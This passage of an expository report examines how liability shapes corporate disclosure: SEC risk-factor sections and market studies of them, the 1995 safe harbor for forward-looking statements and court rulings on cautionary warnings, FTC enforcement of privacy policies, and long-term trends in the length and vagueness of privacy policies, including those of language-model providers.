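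Almost a third of the companies had a section headed "general risk factors". The SEC's amended rule, as quoted in the National Law Review, discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and reserves this heading for any they do list. The risks listed there included cybersecurity, climate change and weak financial controls, which a company could easily describe in terms specific to itself.

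Companies must also update their risk factors in quarterly reports if something material has changed. Kingsley and Jaconi checked the first quarterly report that each of 427 companies filed after April 2, 2025, the day President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Only 94 had changed their risk factors, and 81 of those mentioned trade policy. The other 333 reported no changes. About two thirds of them said that nothing material had changed, and about 8 percent left the section out.

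A broad warning makes it easier to skip an update. If a company warned in February that trade policy might change, it can argue in May that investors already know. But some of the 333 may have had little exposure to tariffs, and others may have described the danger in detail in annual reports filed after the election. One can't say how many should have written something new without knowing how badly the tariffs hurt each company.

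### Whether the risk section informs investors

Long, repetitive text can still contain new information. Researchers usually look for it by checking whether prices, trading or later events correspond to what companies wrote.

The first results were encouraging. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) counted how often a list of risk-related words appeared in filings from the first years of the requirement. As Hope and colleagues recount, companies with more debt wrote more about its risks. Companies that used more risk words also had more volatile shares afterwards, even after adjustment for earlier volatility. According to Lyle and colleagues, the same study linked risk disclosure to smaller gaps between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share, a sign that some traders no longer knew much more than others.

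Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted the sentences containing words of uncertainty in whole annual reports. When a company's count rose from one year to the next, investors traded more in the three days around the filing, and the shares were more volatile afterwards. The link was weaker for increases specific to one company than for those shared across its industry, which counts against the view that the risk factor section is valuable for its company-specific information. Both studies also have the problem that a company in visible trouble will probably write more about risk and have volatile shares whether or not anyone reads the text.

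Chiu and two co-authors (2017) studied lenders instead of shareholders. They used credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a company's failure to repay. Swap prices fell significantly once companies' risk factors became available. Lenders had apparently been charging extra for uncertainty about their exposure, which the disclosures reduced.

In a sample of 14,865 annual reports, Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved slightly more when risk sections were more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was also associated with about 2 percent more trading. Both effects were detectable only among companies that spent nothing on research and development, although for share prices the difference between these companies and the others was not statistically significant. Companies with research to protect also wrote less specifically, so their risk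 sections may have given investors less to react to.

Lyle and colleagues tracked individual warnings instead of words. They collected 33,797 annual reports from 2006 to 2019 and identified each risk factor by its bold or italic caption. They then used a program to match captions from one year to the next and find the risks each company had added or removed. In its list for 2011, for example, Chevron added a caption about "inherent risks and hazards" that need continuous oversight and left one about commodity prices unchanged. The fifth of companies that changed their lists most added or removed 15.8 risk factors a year on average, and the fifth that changed least added or removed fewer than one.

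To measure what investors made of this, the paper uses the variance risk premium. Traders can use options to insure themselves against large swings in a share's price, and they usually pay for bigger swings than actually occur. The overpayment reflects how unsure they are about the size of the risk. It can be written as:

Premium = ln(variance implied by option prices ÷ variance that followed)

Lyle and colleagues paired companies that changed many risk factors with companies that changed few. Each pair had the same industry, filing date and profit or loss status, and was similar in size, past volatility and other respects. The average premium was 0.41 for companies that changed many risk factors and 0.46 for those that changed few, which means option prices implied about 51 percent and 58 percent more variance than later occurred. The difference shrank to about 0.04 after further adjustments,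 and to less than 0.02 when they split all companies at the median instead of comparing the extremes. The change in the section's length had no detectable relationship with the premium.

A smaller premium could also mean that the shares moved more than expected, since the formula divides by the variance that followed. The researchers got a similar result when they replaced that variance with a forecast made in advance. In their 2022 summary of the work, Lyle, Riedl and Siano add that removing risk factors had an effect of its own, and that the effect was strongest for warnings that moved furthest up or down the list. Investors may learn more from a deleted or reordered warning than from another page of text. The matching can't rule out every other explanation, though. A company that rewrites half its risk factors has probably had an eventful year, and investors may have learned about those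 events elsewhere.

Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, challenge the optimistic findings. They compared how share, option and bond markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures in filings from 2006 to 2008 and from 2009 to 2014. All three markets reacted in the early period, in line with the earlier research. In the later period, the reactions were significantly weaker, and so was the link between risk disclosures and companies' later Altman Z-scores, which estimate the risk of bankruptcy from a company's accounts.

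Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from newly added warnings and, in the option and bond markets, also from the removal of old ones, rather than from warnings that companies repeat every year. Companies were still revising the section after the crisis, but their revisions were less informative.

### How far the findings can be reconciled

Some of the results that seem contradictory are compatible. Suppose a company reveals that one customer buys half its output. Investors learn that the company is riskier than they thought, so its shares may become more volatile, as Kravet and Muslu found. But investors also have a better idea of how risky it is, so they may pay less for insurance against surprises, as Lyle and colleagues found. This account doesn't fit the results of Koelbl, Laschinger and colleagues (2021), who studied US property trusts from 2005 to 2019 and found that,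 for most risk factors, disclosure reduced volatility. But property is an unusual industry, because investors can value many of the assets separately.

The conflict over newly added warnings is harder to resolve. Beatty and colleagues found that these warnings lost much of their effect after 2008, but Lyle and colleagues found an effect in a sample drawn mostly from later years. The result from Lyle and colleagues may depend on extreme cases. A company that replaces fifteen risk factors has probably changed in some important way, and investors would notice, but they learn very little when a company adds one paragraph on cybersecurity because its competitors did. If such minor additions became more common after the crisis, the average reaction would fall even though large revisions still contained news. The result does weaken as the sample includes less extreme companies, which is consistent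 with this explanation. The sample also combines all the years from 2006, so a strong effect in the early years could be raising the average.

The years from 2006 to 2008 may also be a poor baseline. The section was new, so many companies were describing their risks in an annual report for the first time, and a financial crisis had made investors unusually attentive to risk. Markets would probably have reacted less in later years even if the quality of the text had stayed the same. The weaker link with the Z-score is the best reason to think the text itself got worse, because that score comes from a company's accounts and doesn't depend on how closely investors read.

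On balance, the risk section informs investors modestly, and less than it did at first. Most of the new information is in the specific details and major revisions. Longer sections are not more informative, at least by the measure Lyle and colleagues used.

### The part that liability might explain

New requirements fit the timing of the growth in risk text much better than lawsuits do. The most generic text also came from companies with stable share prices, whose shareholders usually have less reason to sue, so the evidence doesn't support attributing the whole trend to lawsuits.

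However, the effects of requirements and liability are hard to separate. Part of what Dyer and colleagues attribute to new rules may be due to fear of the consequences of breaking them. The SEC also imposed the risk-factor requirement on companies all at once. There was no similar group of American companies that had to write a risk section but couldn't be sued over it, or that could be sued over one but didn't have to write it.

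Liability is most plausible as an explanation for why companies ignored the instruction to leave out generic risks. The requirement explains why a stable company has a risk section, but not why it includes warnings that the SEC told it to omit. The difference in penalties might explain those warnings, since a needless one may draw a letter like the one Eagle Materials received, while a missing one can lead to a lawsuit and, as Lyle and colleagues note, to senior managers losing pay or their jobs.

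Companies may also use boilerplate because it is easy. A company with few unusual risks still has to fill the section, and copying a competitor's warnings takes little effort, so a drafter with no fear of lawsuits might produce the same text.

The weaker market reactions after 2008 raise the same difficulty. According to Lyle and colleagues, the work by Beatty and colleagues suggests that companies had become more concerned with litigation. But SEC staff were also pressing companies for more risk disclosure in those years, and a company could satisfy them by adding warnings that told investors little.

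Nelson and Pritchard come closer to separating these causes by comparing high-risk and low-risk firms. Their comparison depends on a part of US law that directly rewards companies for the warnings they write.

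## The US safe harbor for forward-looking statements

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed over President Clinton's veto in December 1995, gave companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Investors had been suing companies whose forecasts turned out wrong, and members of Congress worried that managers were withholding forecasts as a result. The safe harbor protects a statement from liability if it meets certain conditions, and one way to meet them is to publish meaningful warnings with the statement.

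### How the protection works

The safe harbor in the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* covers forward-looking statements, which include predictions of revenue, managers' plans for future products and the assumptions behind either. A company has two main defences for such a statement and needs only one of them. It can show that it labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could lead to a different result. It also wins if the investor can't prove that the executive behind the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

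Suppose the valve maker that depends on Harlan Steel forecasts annual sales of $90 million and warns that losing this supplier would stop production. Harlan Steel then closes, and sales reach only $60 million. Investors who sue over the forecast will probably lose because of the warning. Without the warning, they could win only by proving that an executive knew the $90 million figure was false.

Many courts accept a good warning as a defence even if the executive knew the statement was false. This majority view relies on the word "or" between the statute's two defences. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* also argues that a good warning is a complete defence. Brinker (2012), in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*, objects that this protects fraud, and proposes that judges treat a warning as meaningful only if it reasonably reveals what the company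 knew.

The safe harbor applies only to suits by private parties such as investors, so the SEC can still bring its own case. It also excludes forecasts a company makes in its initial public offering or in its formal financial statements.

A company sued by investors will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case at once. The bill printed with the White House's *Veto of H.R. 1058* (1995) suspends discovery while the judge considers the request. Discovery is the stage at which a company must hand over internal documents and its executives must answer questions under oath. It is expensive and may turn up emails that prove the investors' case, so a company that fails to get an early dismissal has a strong reason to settle. A judge can rule on a warning using only the forecast and the warning, which are both public, but will find it harder to decide what an executive knew without seeing the emails.

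*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* found that when a judge ruled a company's warnings inadequate, the odds of the case being dismissed were about a seventh of what they were otherwise. Part of that gap is automatic, because the ruling removes one of the grounds for dismissal.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The committee that settled the final text wrote in its report that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice", as Nelson and Pritchard quote it. The committee said warnings must contain substantive information about factors that could realistically make the forecast wrong. But it didn't expect companies to list every such factor, or even the one that eventually makes the forecast wrong. Clinton supported a safe harbor for companies that publish meaningful warnings, but he complained in his veto message that the committee's explanation weakened the bill's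 requirement, and he predicted that judges would use the explanation to dismiss legitimate claims.

### What judges accept as a meaningful warning

The first appeals court to interpret the safe harbor read it broadly, according to FindLaw's *Eleventh Circuit Dismisses Complaint Under 1995 Safe Harbor Provision*. Investors in the drug maker Ivax complained that the company had listed several risks to its forecasts but left out a goodwill writedown, an admission that a business it had bought was worth less than its accounts showed. In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit and held that a company need not warn of every risk. The SEC asked the court to clarify its opinion because it feared that a company could now knowingly leave out a fact far more important than anything on its list and still have a "meaningful" warning.

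Five years later, in *Asher v. Baxter Int'l Inc* (2004), the Seventh Circuit refused to dismiss an investor suit against Baxter, a medical products company, at an early stage. Judge Frank Easterbrook couldn't tell from public documents alone whether Baxter had warned investors about the risks that mattered most at the time, so the investors were entitled to discovery. His opinion contains the line "the cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed," which drafters remember and which the law firm Perkins Coie quoted to its clients. Baxter was still fighting the case more than three years later, when Easterbrook (2007) wrote another opinion in it.

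Perkins Coie thought the ruling threatened the safe harbor's main benefit, although it bound federal courts in only three states. Some commentators worried that companies would be less likely to make forecasts. A lawyer at Paul, Weiss later wrote that fears of the safe harbor's demise had not come true.

American Express won its case even though the court rejected its argument about its warning to investors. According to Cydney Posner, a lawyer at Cooley, the company lost $182 million on junk bonds and related investments in the first quarter of 2001. In a report filed on May 15, it told investors that it expected substantially lower losses for the rest of the year, but warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could cause further losses. Earlier that month, the chief executive had learned that more losses were coming, though nobody yet knew how large they would be. In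 July the company wrote down its portfolio by $826 million.

In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit found the company's warning close to boilerplate. The judges paraphrased it as "if our portfolio deteriorates, then there will be losses in our portfolio". The company had used the same words in an earlier press release, before the facts changed. The judges still dismissed the suit because the investors hadn't shown that executives knew the forecast was false. The company seemed to have been trying in good faith to work out its losses. This weakens the penalty for boilerplate, since an honest company that writes a useless warning can still rely on the other defence.

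The April 2026 ruling for MongoDB shows how little detail a judge may require. Investors alleged that a pricing change had slowed the growth of Atlas, the company's cloud database. The warnings that Katten reprints mention Atlas by name and disclose that some customers had chosen not to renew. They contain no figures and don't mention the new pricing, and one of them covers a failure to take advantage of growth opportunities "for any reason". A drafter could reasonably conclude that the safest warning names the product but leaves the possible causes unspecified.

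Making a warning more precise can even create liability. Katten reprints a judge's explanation from a case against the drug maker Mylan. A warning that "input prices may rise next quarter" implies nothing about today's prices. But if a company warns that the price of its main input may rise above $5, investors will assume that it is below $5 now, and they will be misled if the company is already paying $6.

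Leaving out a number can be just as legally risky when the number describes the present. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, warned in its prospectus that a shift towards cheaper sensors for driver-assistance systems would reduce its profit margins. In February 2026 a federal judge agreed that the warning was not boilerplate, but let the suit continue because Hesai hadn't disclosed how much lower the margins on those sensors already were. The Mylan and Hesai rulings give companies a reason to keep statements about the future vague while reporting current facts precisely.

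The opinions that Cazier and colleagues read show how common each line of reasoning is. In 409 opinions from 1996 to 2015 that ruled on a company's warnings, judges accepted them 264 times and rejected them 145 times. The main reasons were:

| Ruling | Judge's reason | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | It warned of risks that could change the results, as the Act requires | 94 |
| Adequate | It was specific or tailored to the company | 57 |
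| Adequate | It named the risk that later occurred | 56 |
| Adequate | It was long or covered many risks | 30 |
| Adequate | It resembled wording that other courts had accepted | 13 |
| Inadequate | It left out a material risk | 51 |
| Inadequate | It left out facts and so was misleading | 46 |
| Inadequate | It was vague or boilerplate | 35 |
| Inadequate | No warning accompanied the forecast | 35 |
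| Inadequate | The "risk" was already happening | 20 |

In another 47 opinions, judges accepted the warnings without clearly explaining why. Judges do punish boilerplate, as the committee intended, but they cited omissions almost three times as often. Despite the Ivax ruling, a company is also better off if its list of warnings happens to include whatever goes wrong, which is a good reason to make the list long.

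### Risks that have already occurred

The last reason in the table has become more important in recent years. The exercise bike maker Peloton warned investors that it might end up with too much inventory and have to sell it at a discount. In 2025 the Second Circuit let a suit over this warning proceed, because the investors plausibly alleged that Peloton already had too many bikes and was discounting them.

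The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in February 2026 against Funko, a maker of collectible toys. Funko had warned that problems with its inventory, warehouse and computer systems could occur when, according to the investors, all of them were already occurring. The judges reasoned that a warning about what "could" happen implies that it hasn't happened yet. That makes the warning partly a statement about the present, so the safe harbor didn't protect it.

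The best-known dispute of this kind involved Facebook. In its annual report for 2016, the company warned that outsiders might improperly obtain or misuse its users' data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already obtained the data of tens of millions of users, and shareholders alleged that Facebook knew about the misuse. The Ninth Circuit let their claim go ahead in 2023, even though nobody could have known at the time of the report how much the episode would hurt the business. The Supreme Court heard arguments in an appeal in November 2024 but dismissed the case later that month without ruling on it, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands.

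Other judges have taken a narrower view of what a warning implies. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit described risk disclosures as "inherently prospective in nature" and not meant to tell investors about harm already under way. In a 2024 case against the software company SolarWinds, a New York judge observed that claims based on the text of a warning remain fairly rare.

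These rulings should make risk sections more informative, because a company that has suffered a data breach now has good reason to mention it. But lawyers can also comply with a phrase such as "we have in the past experienced, and may in the future experience, security incidents", which would be true of almost every large company. The phrase protects a company against the charge that it presented a real event as hypothetical, though after the Hesai ruling it may not be enough if the incident was serious.

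### Companies that expect lawsuits

Nelson and Pritchard asked whether companies at greater risk of being sued write better warnings. They estimated each company's annual risk of a securities class action from its size, share returns, trading volume and similar data. The median risk was 0.7 percent, but the average in the top 10 percent of companies was 13 percent. They drew their 181 high-risk firms at random from companies that had ranked in the top 10 percent at least once between 1996 and 2004. The 112 low-risk firms came from companies that had never ranked in the top 40 percent.

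The study measured how much companies updated their warnings by counting the three-word phrases that appeared in a company's warnings both this year and last year, and dividing by the number that appeared in either. Identical texts score 1, and the warnings of two different companies typically score about 0.01. Before 2005, the median score was 0.59 for firms at high risk of being sued and 0.78 for those at low risk, so even the high-risk firms reused much of their text.

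The table compares high-risk firms with low-risk firms after adjusting for size, auditor, the style of the rest of the report and other differences:

| Measure | Voluntary warnings, 1996–2004 | Compulsory warnings, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3.7 times as many | 2.0 times as many |
| Overlap with last year | 0.13 lower | No clear difference, leaving out 2005 |
| Fog score | 1.8 points lower | No clear difference |

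The gap between high-risk and low-risk firms narrowed mainly because low-risk firms improved their disclosures once the SEC required them to write a risk section. This suggests that the safe harbor alone had worked only for companies that expected to need it.

The early gap may have causes other than fear of lawsuits. The estimated chance of a suit rises when a company's shares have fallen sharply, and such a company has more bad news to describe regardless of legal risk. But Nelson and Pritchard found some evidence that the safe harbor mattered. It protects only forward-looking statements, so companies that make many of them have more use for warnings, and those companies wrote longer, fresher and more readable warnings.

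The results were weaker when the researchers followed the same companies over time, which is a better test than comparing different companies. In the voluntary period, a rise of ten percentage points in a company's chance of being sued came with warnings about 124 words longer. Companies didn't update more of the text or make it easier to read, and they didn't cut anything when the risk fell. These results support only the claim that the threat of a lawsuit makes warnings longer.

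Marwaha (2023), in *Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that the threat of lawsuits makes companies' risk disclosures harder to read. She measured the threat by the chance that judges appointed by Democratic presidents will dominate a three-judge panel in the company's regional appeals court. Earlier research suggests that such judges are less friendly to business. A company can't influence who sits on the court, so its own bad news can't explain changes in this measure. Companies facing a higher threat used more complex language, measured by sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The effect was stronger for companies with bad news. Companies with more complex risk sections also had wider gaps between the buying and selling prices of their shares, a sign that some investors knew more than others.

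Varied vocabulary is a doubtful measure of complexity, since a company that describes more risks will need a wider range of words. Marwaha's finding also doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because Nelson and Pritchard found more readable warnings among high-risk firms only while warnings were voluntary. After 2005, their high-risk firms had slightly worse unadjusted Fog scores than the low-risk firms.

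### How judges and SEC staff respond

Cazier, McMullin and Treu started with companies whose warnings a judge had already assessed. As described earlier, judges ruled more favorably on longer and less specific warnings in those 144 lawsuits. They compared each company's text with that of its most similar competitor, so the result isn't simply because some businesses have more to warn about. Wording that a company shared with its industry made no clear difference to the ruling.

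The legal disadvantage of being specific came mainly from naming people, places and organizations, not from giving figures. Hope and colleagues found that investors' trading, by contrast, responded most to dates and sums of money. A company might therefore be able to give investors the details they use most without weakening its defence much.

The courtroom estimate is fragile, however. The 144 lawsuits supplied more than 230 yearly observations, because a suit that covers three annual reports counts three times even though the judge ruled only once. The published effect sizes also come from a model that adjusts for industry, year, region and twenty topics, which is many variables for so few cases. Simpler models found effects in the same direction.

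Cazier and colleagues also studied the letters that SEC staff send companies about their risk factors. About one company in twenty received such a letter in a given year, so the half-percentage-point advantage of standardized wording described earlier is roughly a tenth of a company's chance of receiving one. Only wording common in the company's own industry helped, while wording common across all industries had no effect, probably because SEC staff specialize by industry and notice a filing that differs from those of similar companies. In 84 of the 200 letters that the researchers read, staff asked for more specific information.

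### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies' findings on length are consistent, but their findings on specificity can't be compared because Nelson and Pritchard didn't measure it. The main difficulty is that Cazier and colleagues observed only companies that investors chose to sue.

In a hypothetical example, 100 companies give precise warnings and 100 give vague ones. All of them miss their forecasts, and 20 in each group have left out something serious. Lawyers can see that most of the precise warnings would hold up in court, so they sue only the 20 companies in that group that left something out, and they win every ruling. The vague warnings are harder to assess, so lawyers sue 60 of those companies and win 20 rulings. Both groups lose the same number of rulings, and the companies with vague warnings face three times as many suits. But a researcher would find that judges rejected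 100 percent of the precise warnings they ruled on and only 33 percent of the vague ones.

Nobody knows how much of the courtroom result comes from this selection. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often investors sue companies with precise warnings and companies with vague ones after similar bad news. The study of share offerings mentioned earlier linked boilerplate to more litigation, but forecasts made in initial public offerings fall outside the safe harbor.

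Even if the pattern is only a selection effect, it could influence drafting. Lawyers learn from published rulings, which don't cover suits that nobody filed. A lawyer who studied these opinions would see vague warnings survive more often and might advise clients to use them.

### Forecasts and lawsuits after the Act

Congress wanted companies to disclose more forecasts, and early evidence suggests that they did. *Protecting Forward Looking Statements* (De la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin, 2020), a preliminary draft, summarizes a study by Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), which found that high-technology companies disclosed more about their prospects after the Act, especially those that had faced the greatest risk of being sued. Because the increase was larger among high-risk companies, the technology boom alone is less likely to explain it. But according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*,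 the SEC observed that companies at first didn't use the safe harbor to improve their forecasts. One explanation was that judges had given little guidance on how it worked.

Lawsuits over forecasts also became less successful. Nelson and Pritchard cite research finding that judges were more likely to dismiss such suits after 1995, and that companies that warned of disappointing earnings were less likely to be sued. The safe harbor can't be the only reason, because the same Act made all securities fraud cases harder to bring by requiring investors to present stronger evidence of intent at the start.

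Less fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more disclosure. De la Parra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Naughton and three co-authors in which companies issued fewer forecasts after their litigation risk fell. Managers sometimes publish bad news early to avoid a later suit, and they have less reason to do so when suits are less likely.

The Act clearly produced one kind of standard wording. Companies began to label their forecasts by listing the words that mark them, such as "expect" and "believe", and the judges in the American Express case accepted such a list. For a draft paper, De la Parra and colleagues searched 132,303 annual reports and found that the share with a list rose from 13 percent to 91 percent in about two decades. Companies seemed to copy the practice from others in their industry, but only in the first seven years. The lists vary, and the researchers argue that managers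 choose the words to suit their circumstances. Even so, investors learn very little from the lists, because they already know that a word like "expect" refers to the future.

Such wording may still help investors indirectly. A research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reports that after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in 2005, companies that had never published any began to make more forward-looking statements than other companies did, probably because their new warnings qualified them for the safe harbor. The researchers acknowledge that this incentive also led companies to include long passages that look like boilerplate, but they found that investors were better informed overall. However, the extra statements were mostly positive and described prospects in words instead of figures, which made them the easiest kind for an optimistic manager to make.

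## Privacy policies under US deception enforcement

US securities law makes companies write about their risks and rewards them for good warnings. For many years, US privacy law did neither for most businesses. They usually didn't have to publish a privacy policy, but if they published one and then broke it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could take action. Privacy policies are therefore the closest example of what companies write when they are liable mainly for broken promises, the kind of liability that should give drafters the strongest incentive to be vague.

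### How the FTC came to enforce privacy policies

In the 1990s, websites posted privacy policies mostly to reassure customers and to persuade politicians that no new law was needed. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) cites a finding that only 2 percent of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, while nearly all of the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001. Congress required policies in a few fields, such as banking and websites for children, but no federal law covered the data an ordinary online shop collected.

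A few customers tried to enforce these policies as contracts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued them for breaking their privacy policies. The passengers lost, mainly because they couldn't show damages. One judge also reasoned that "broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims", which suggests that broad wording can itself protect a company from a contract suit.

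The FTC could enforce a privacy policy without a contract, because federal law has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that could affect their decisions. A false sentence in a privacy policy can easily fit this definition. But the agency couldn't write general privacy rules of its own. Solove and Hartzog point out that if a company outside the specially regulated fields had no privacy policy, the FTC "would have nothing to enforce".

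The agency also brought few cases. Solove and Hartzog counted just over 170 privacy complaints between 1997 and early 2014, including nine in 2002 and 24 in 2012. Nearly all ended in settlements, which privacy lawyers study closely for signs of what the agency will tolerate. A typical company was therefore unlikely to become a target, but its lawyers could see fairly well what earlier targets had done wrong.

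### The GeoCities and OkCupid cases

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for more than 2 million members. Its application form asked for optional details, including income, education and marital status. According to the FTC, GeoCities told applicants it wouldn't release these details without their permission, then disclosed them to outside marketers, who sent members advertising they hadn't agreed to receive.

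GeoCities settled without admitting a violation and paid no fine. It had to let members delete their data and get parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under. It also had to post a notice explaining what it collected, why, who would receive it, and how members could see and remove it. The FTC made the order final in February 1999, after which each violation could cost $11,000. The order made GeoCities liable if it failed to publish this information, whereas before it could have avoided liability by promising nothing.

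Nearly three decades later, the FTC brought a similar case against the dating app OkCupid. The app's privacy policy said it might share personal information with service providers, business partners and companies in the same corporate family, and with others only if it told users and let them opt out, according to PYMNTS's *OkCupid Settles FTC Case Alleging Misrepresentation of Privacy Policies*. In 2014, Clarifai, which was developing image recognition systems, contacted one of OkCupid's founders. OkCupid then gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data, according to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026). In March 2026 the FTC alleged that Clarifai was an unrelated third party and that the sharing had broken OkCupid's privacy promises.

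Under the proposed settlement, OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas pay nothing and must not misrepresent how they handle personal data. The settlement doesn't directly address the photos that Clarifai received. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the settlement also doesn't require a compliance program, unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders.

OkCupid's list of possible recipients was fairly broad, but the FTC could enforce it because it was a closed list. If the list had ended with "and other third parties", the transfer would have been consistent with the policy. A lawyer who studied the case would probably add those words to a client's policy. But enforcement came twelve years after the transfer and OkCupid paid nothing, so the case gives companies little reason to fear making a precise promise.

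The FTC has asked for more in a newer case. In July 2026 it sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, with authorities in Utah and California. The FTC alleges that the company gave customers' health information to advertising platforms such as Meta and Snap despite promising to protect patients' privacy. The plaintiffs seek civil penalties in their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), but the suit also concerns billing practices, so a penalty might have little to do with the privacy promise. Hims & Hers replied that its privacy policy lets patients choose how it uses their data, according to the radio station 99 Jamz (2026).

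### Whether the rule rewards promising little

Suppose two dating apps give their users' photos to an AI company. The first had promised never to share photos, while the second had said that it "may share information with third parties for business purposes". Only the first has broken a promise, so a regulator that enforces promises would punish the app whose policy offered users more protection.

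Critics of the FTC have long made this complaint. Solove and Hartzog quote the law professor Allyson Haynes, who wrote in 2007 that enforcement looked at a "website's adherence to its promises, not a general standard of fairness". The agency still describes its work in similar terms. When it announced the OkCupid settlement, the head of its consumer protection bureau, Christopher Mufarrige, said the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

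Solove and Hartzog reply that the FTC has gone well beyond enforcing explicit promises. It has even treated vague wording as deceptive. Echometrix sold software that let parents monitor their children's computers. Its policy said it used information to "improve our services" and to "provide anonymous reporting for internal and external clients", among other purposes. In 2010 the FTC alleged that this was too vague to tell parents that their children's activity went into a database promoted to marketers. Sears disclosed its tracking software in a long license agreement, but the FTC called the disclosure inadequate, partly because the program also recorded secure browsing sessions and some activity unrelated to the internet.

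Promising only "reasonable" security can still expose a company to a deception charge, because the FTC judges such promises against industry standards. In 2013 it charged that Compete, a company that tracked people's web use, had promised "reasonable security measures" and failed to take them.

The FTC can also call a practice unfair without relying on a promise the company made, for example when a company changes its policy and applies the new terms to data it already holds. But the agency must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Emotional harm usually doesn't count, so the FTC might have had trouble using this power on behalf of people whose dating photos went to an AI company. Of the 154 complaints that Solove and Hartzog analyzed, 87 clearly relied on deception and 46 on unfairness.

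According to Tushnet's (2016) review of his book, the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle argues that the FTC used its power to police deception, and increasingly unfairness, to push companies to improve the substance of their policies. This may well be true of the companies the FTC pursued, but it is harder to know what the thousands of others did.

State laws have meanwhile made it risky for companies to say nothing. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information from its residents to post a privacy policy. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect in 2020, added much broader rules. California's privacy agency accused FedEx of sharing website visitors' information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out, and FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy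 Fine Over Ad Tracking*. OkCupid, by contrast, paid nothing over an alleged broken promise.

Under these federal and state rules, the safest policy would mention every practice in broad terms and promise very little. If companies write with the rules in mind, their policies should get longer as they do more with data, and their promises to protect it should become more generic.

### Website policies from 1996 to 2021

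The longest record of privacy policies roughly fits that prediction. For *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) collected 56,416 different policy texts from 2,181 websites, mostly from an internet archive. The average policy had 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. At 250 words a minute, the average policy in 2021 took 17 minutes to read, and the longest, Microsoft's, took more than two and a half hours.

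Policies also became harder to read. One of Wagner's measures is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Plain English text scores above 60, and text that scores below 30 is best suited to university graduates. The average policy scored 37 in 2001, 34 in 2011 and 31 in 2021.

Wagner used a classifier, trained on 115 policies that legal experts had labelled, to find out what the policies described. Policies covered more practices over time. By 2021, 94 percent described the company's own data collection, and 93 percent described outsiders receiving or collecting data. But descriptions of security became less specific after 2018, with companies mentioning generic measures more often, and secure data transfer and formal security programs less often. Wagner takes this as a sign that policies are becoming vaguer, though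 encrypted connections were so common by then that some companies may have seen no reason to mention them.

Some companies were precise about what they would not do. In 2021, almost 32 percent of policies mentioned Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to track the user. Nearly all of those policies said the website ignored the setting. Such a statement is specific and honest, and very hard for the company to break.

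Wagner's most direct measure of vagueness is less convincing. It counts words from a published list of "obfuscating" adjectives and adverbs, such as "mainly" and "significant". The median policy contained 227 such words in March 2018 and 304 in June 2020, mostly because policies grew longer. The share of sentences with at least one such word rose more gradually and reached 72 percent in 2021. But the average sentence also grew by about 0.2 words a year, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain a word from any list.

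New laws account for some of the added length. Policies that mention the CCPA grew by an average of 1,104 words between December 2019 and June 2020, while the others showed no statistically significant change. Wagner found a similar pattern when Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. But the average policy had nearly doubled in length between 2000 and 2011, before either law existed. During those years the FTC was bringing cases, California began to require policies, and websites found new uses for personal data. Word counts alone can't show how much each of these contributed.

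### The policies of language-model providers

AI developers have also had to write privacy policies, and their products and data practices have changed quickly. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) covers 11 providers up to August 2025. It compares 74 versions of the policies of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. For Google and Meta, whose main policies apply to their whole businesses, it uses only the supplementary documents on AI.

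The language-model policies are long compared with those of the web as a whole, but not with those of other well-known companies. The average version had 3,346 words. Tao and colleagues describe this as about 54 percent longer than ordinary software policies, based on an average of 2,178 words in a large collection of website policies from March 2019. The policies in Wagner's collection, which come mostly from popular websites, averaged 3,599 words that month.

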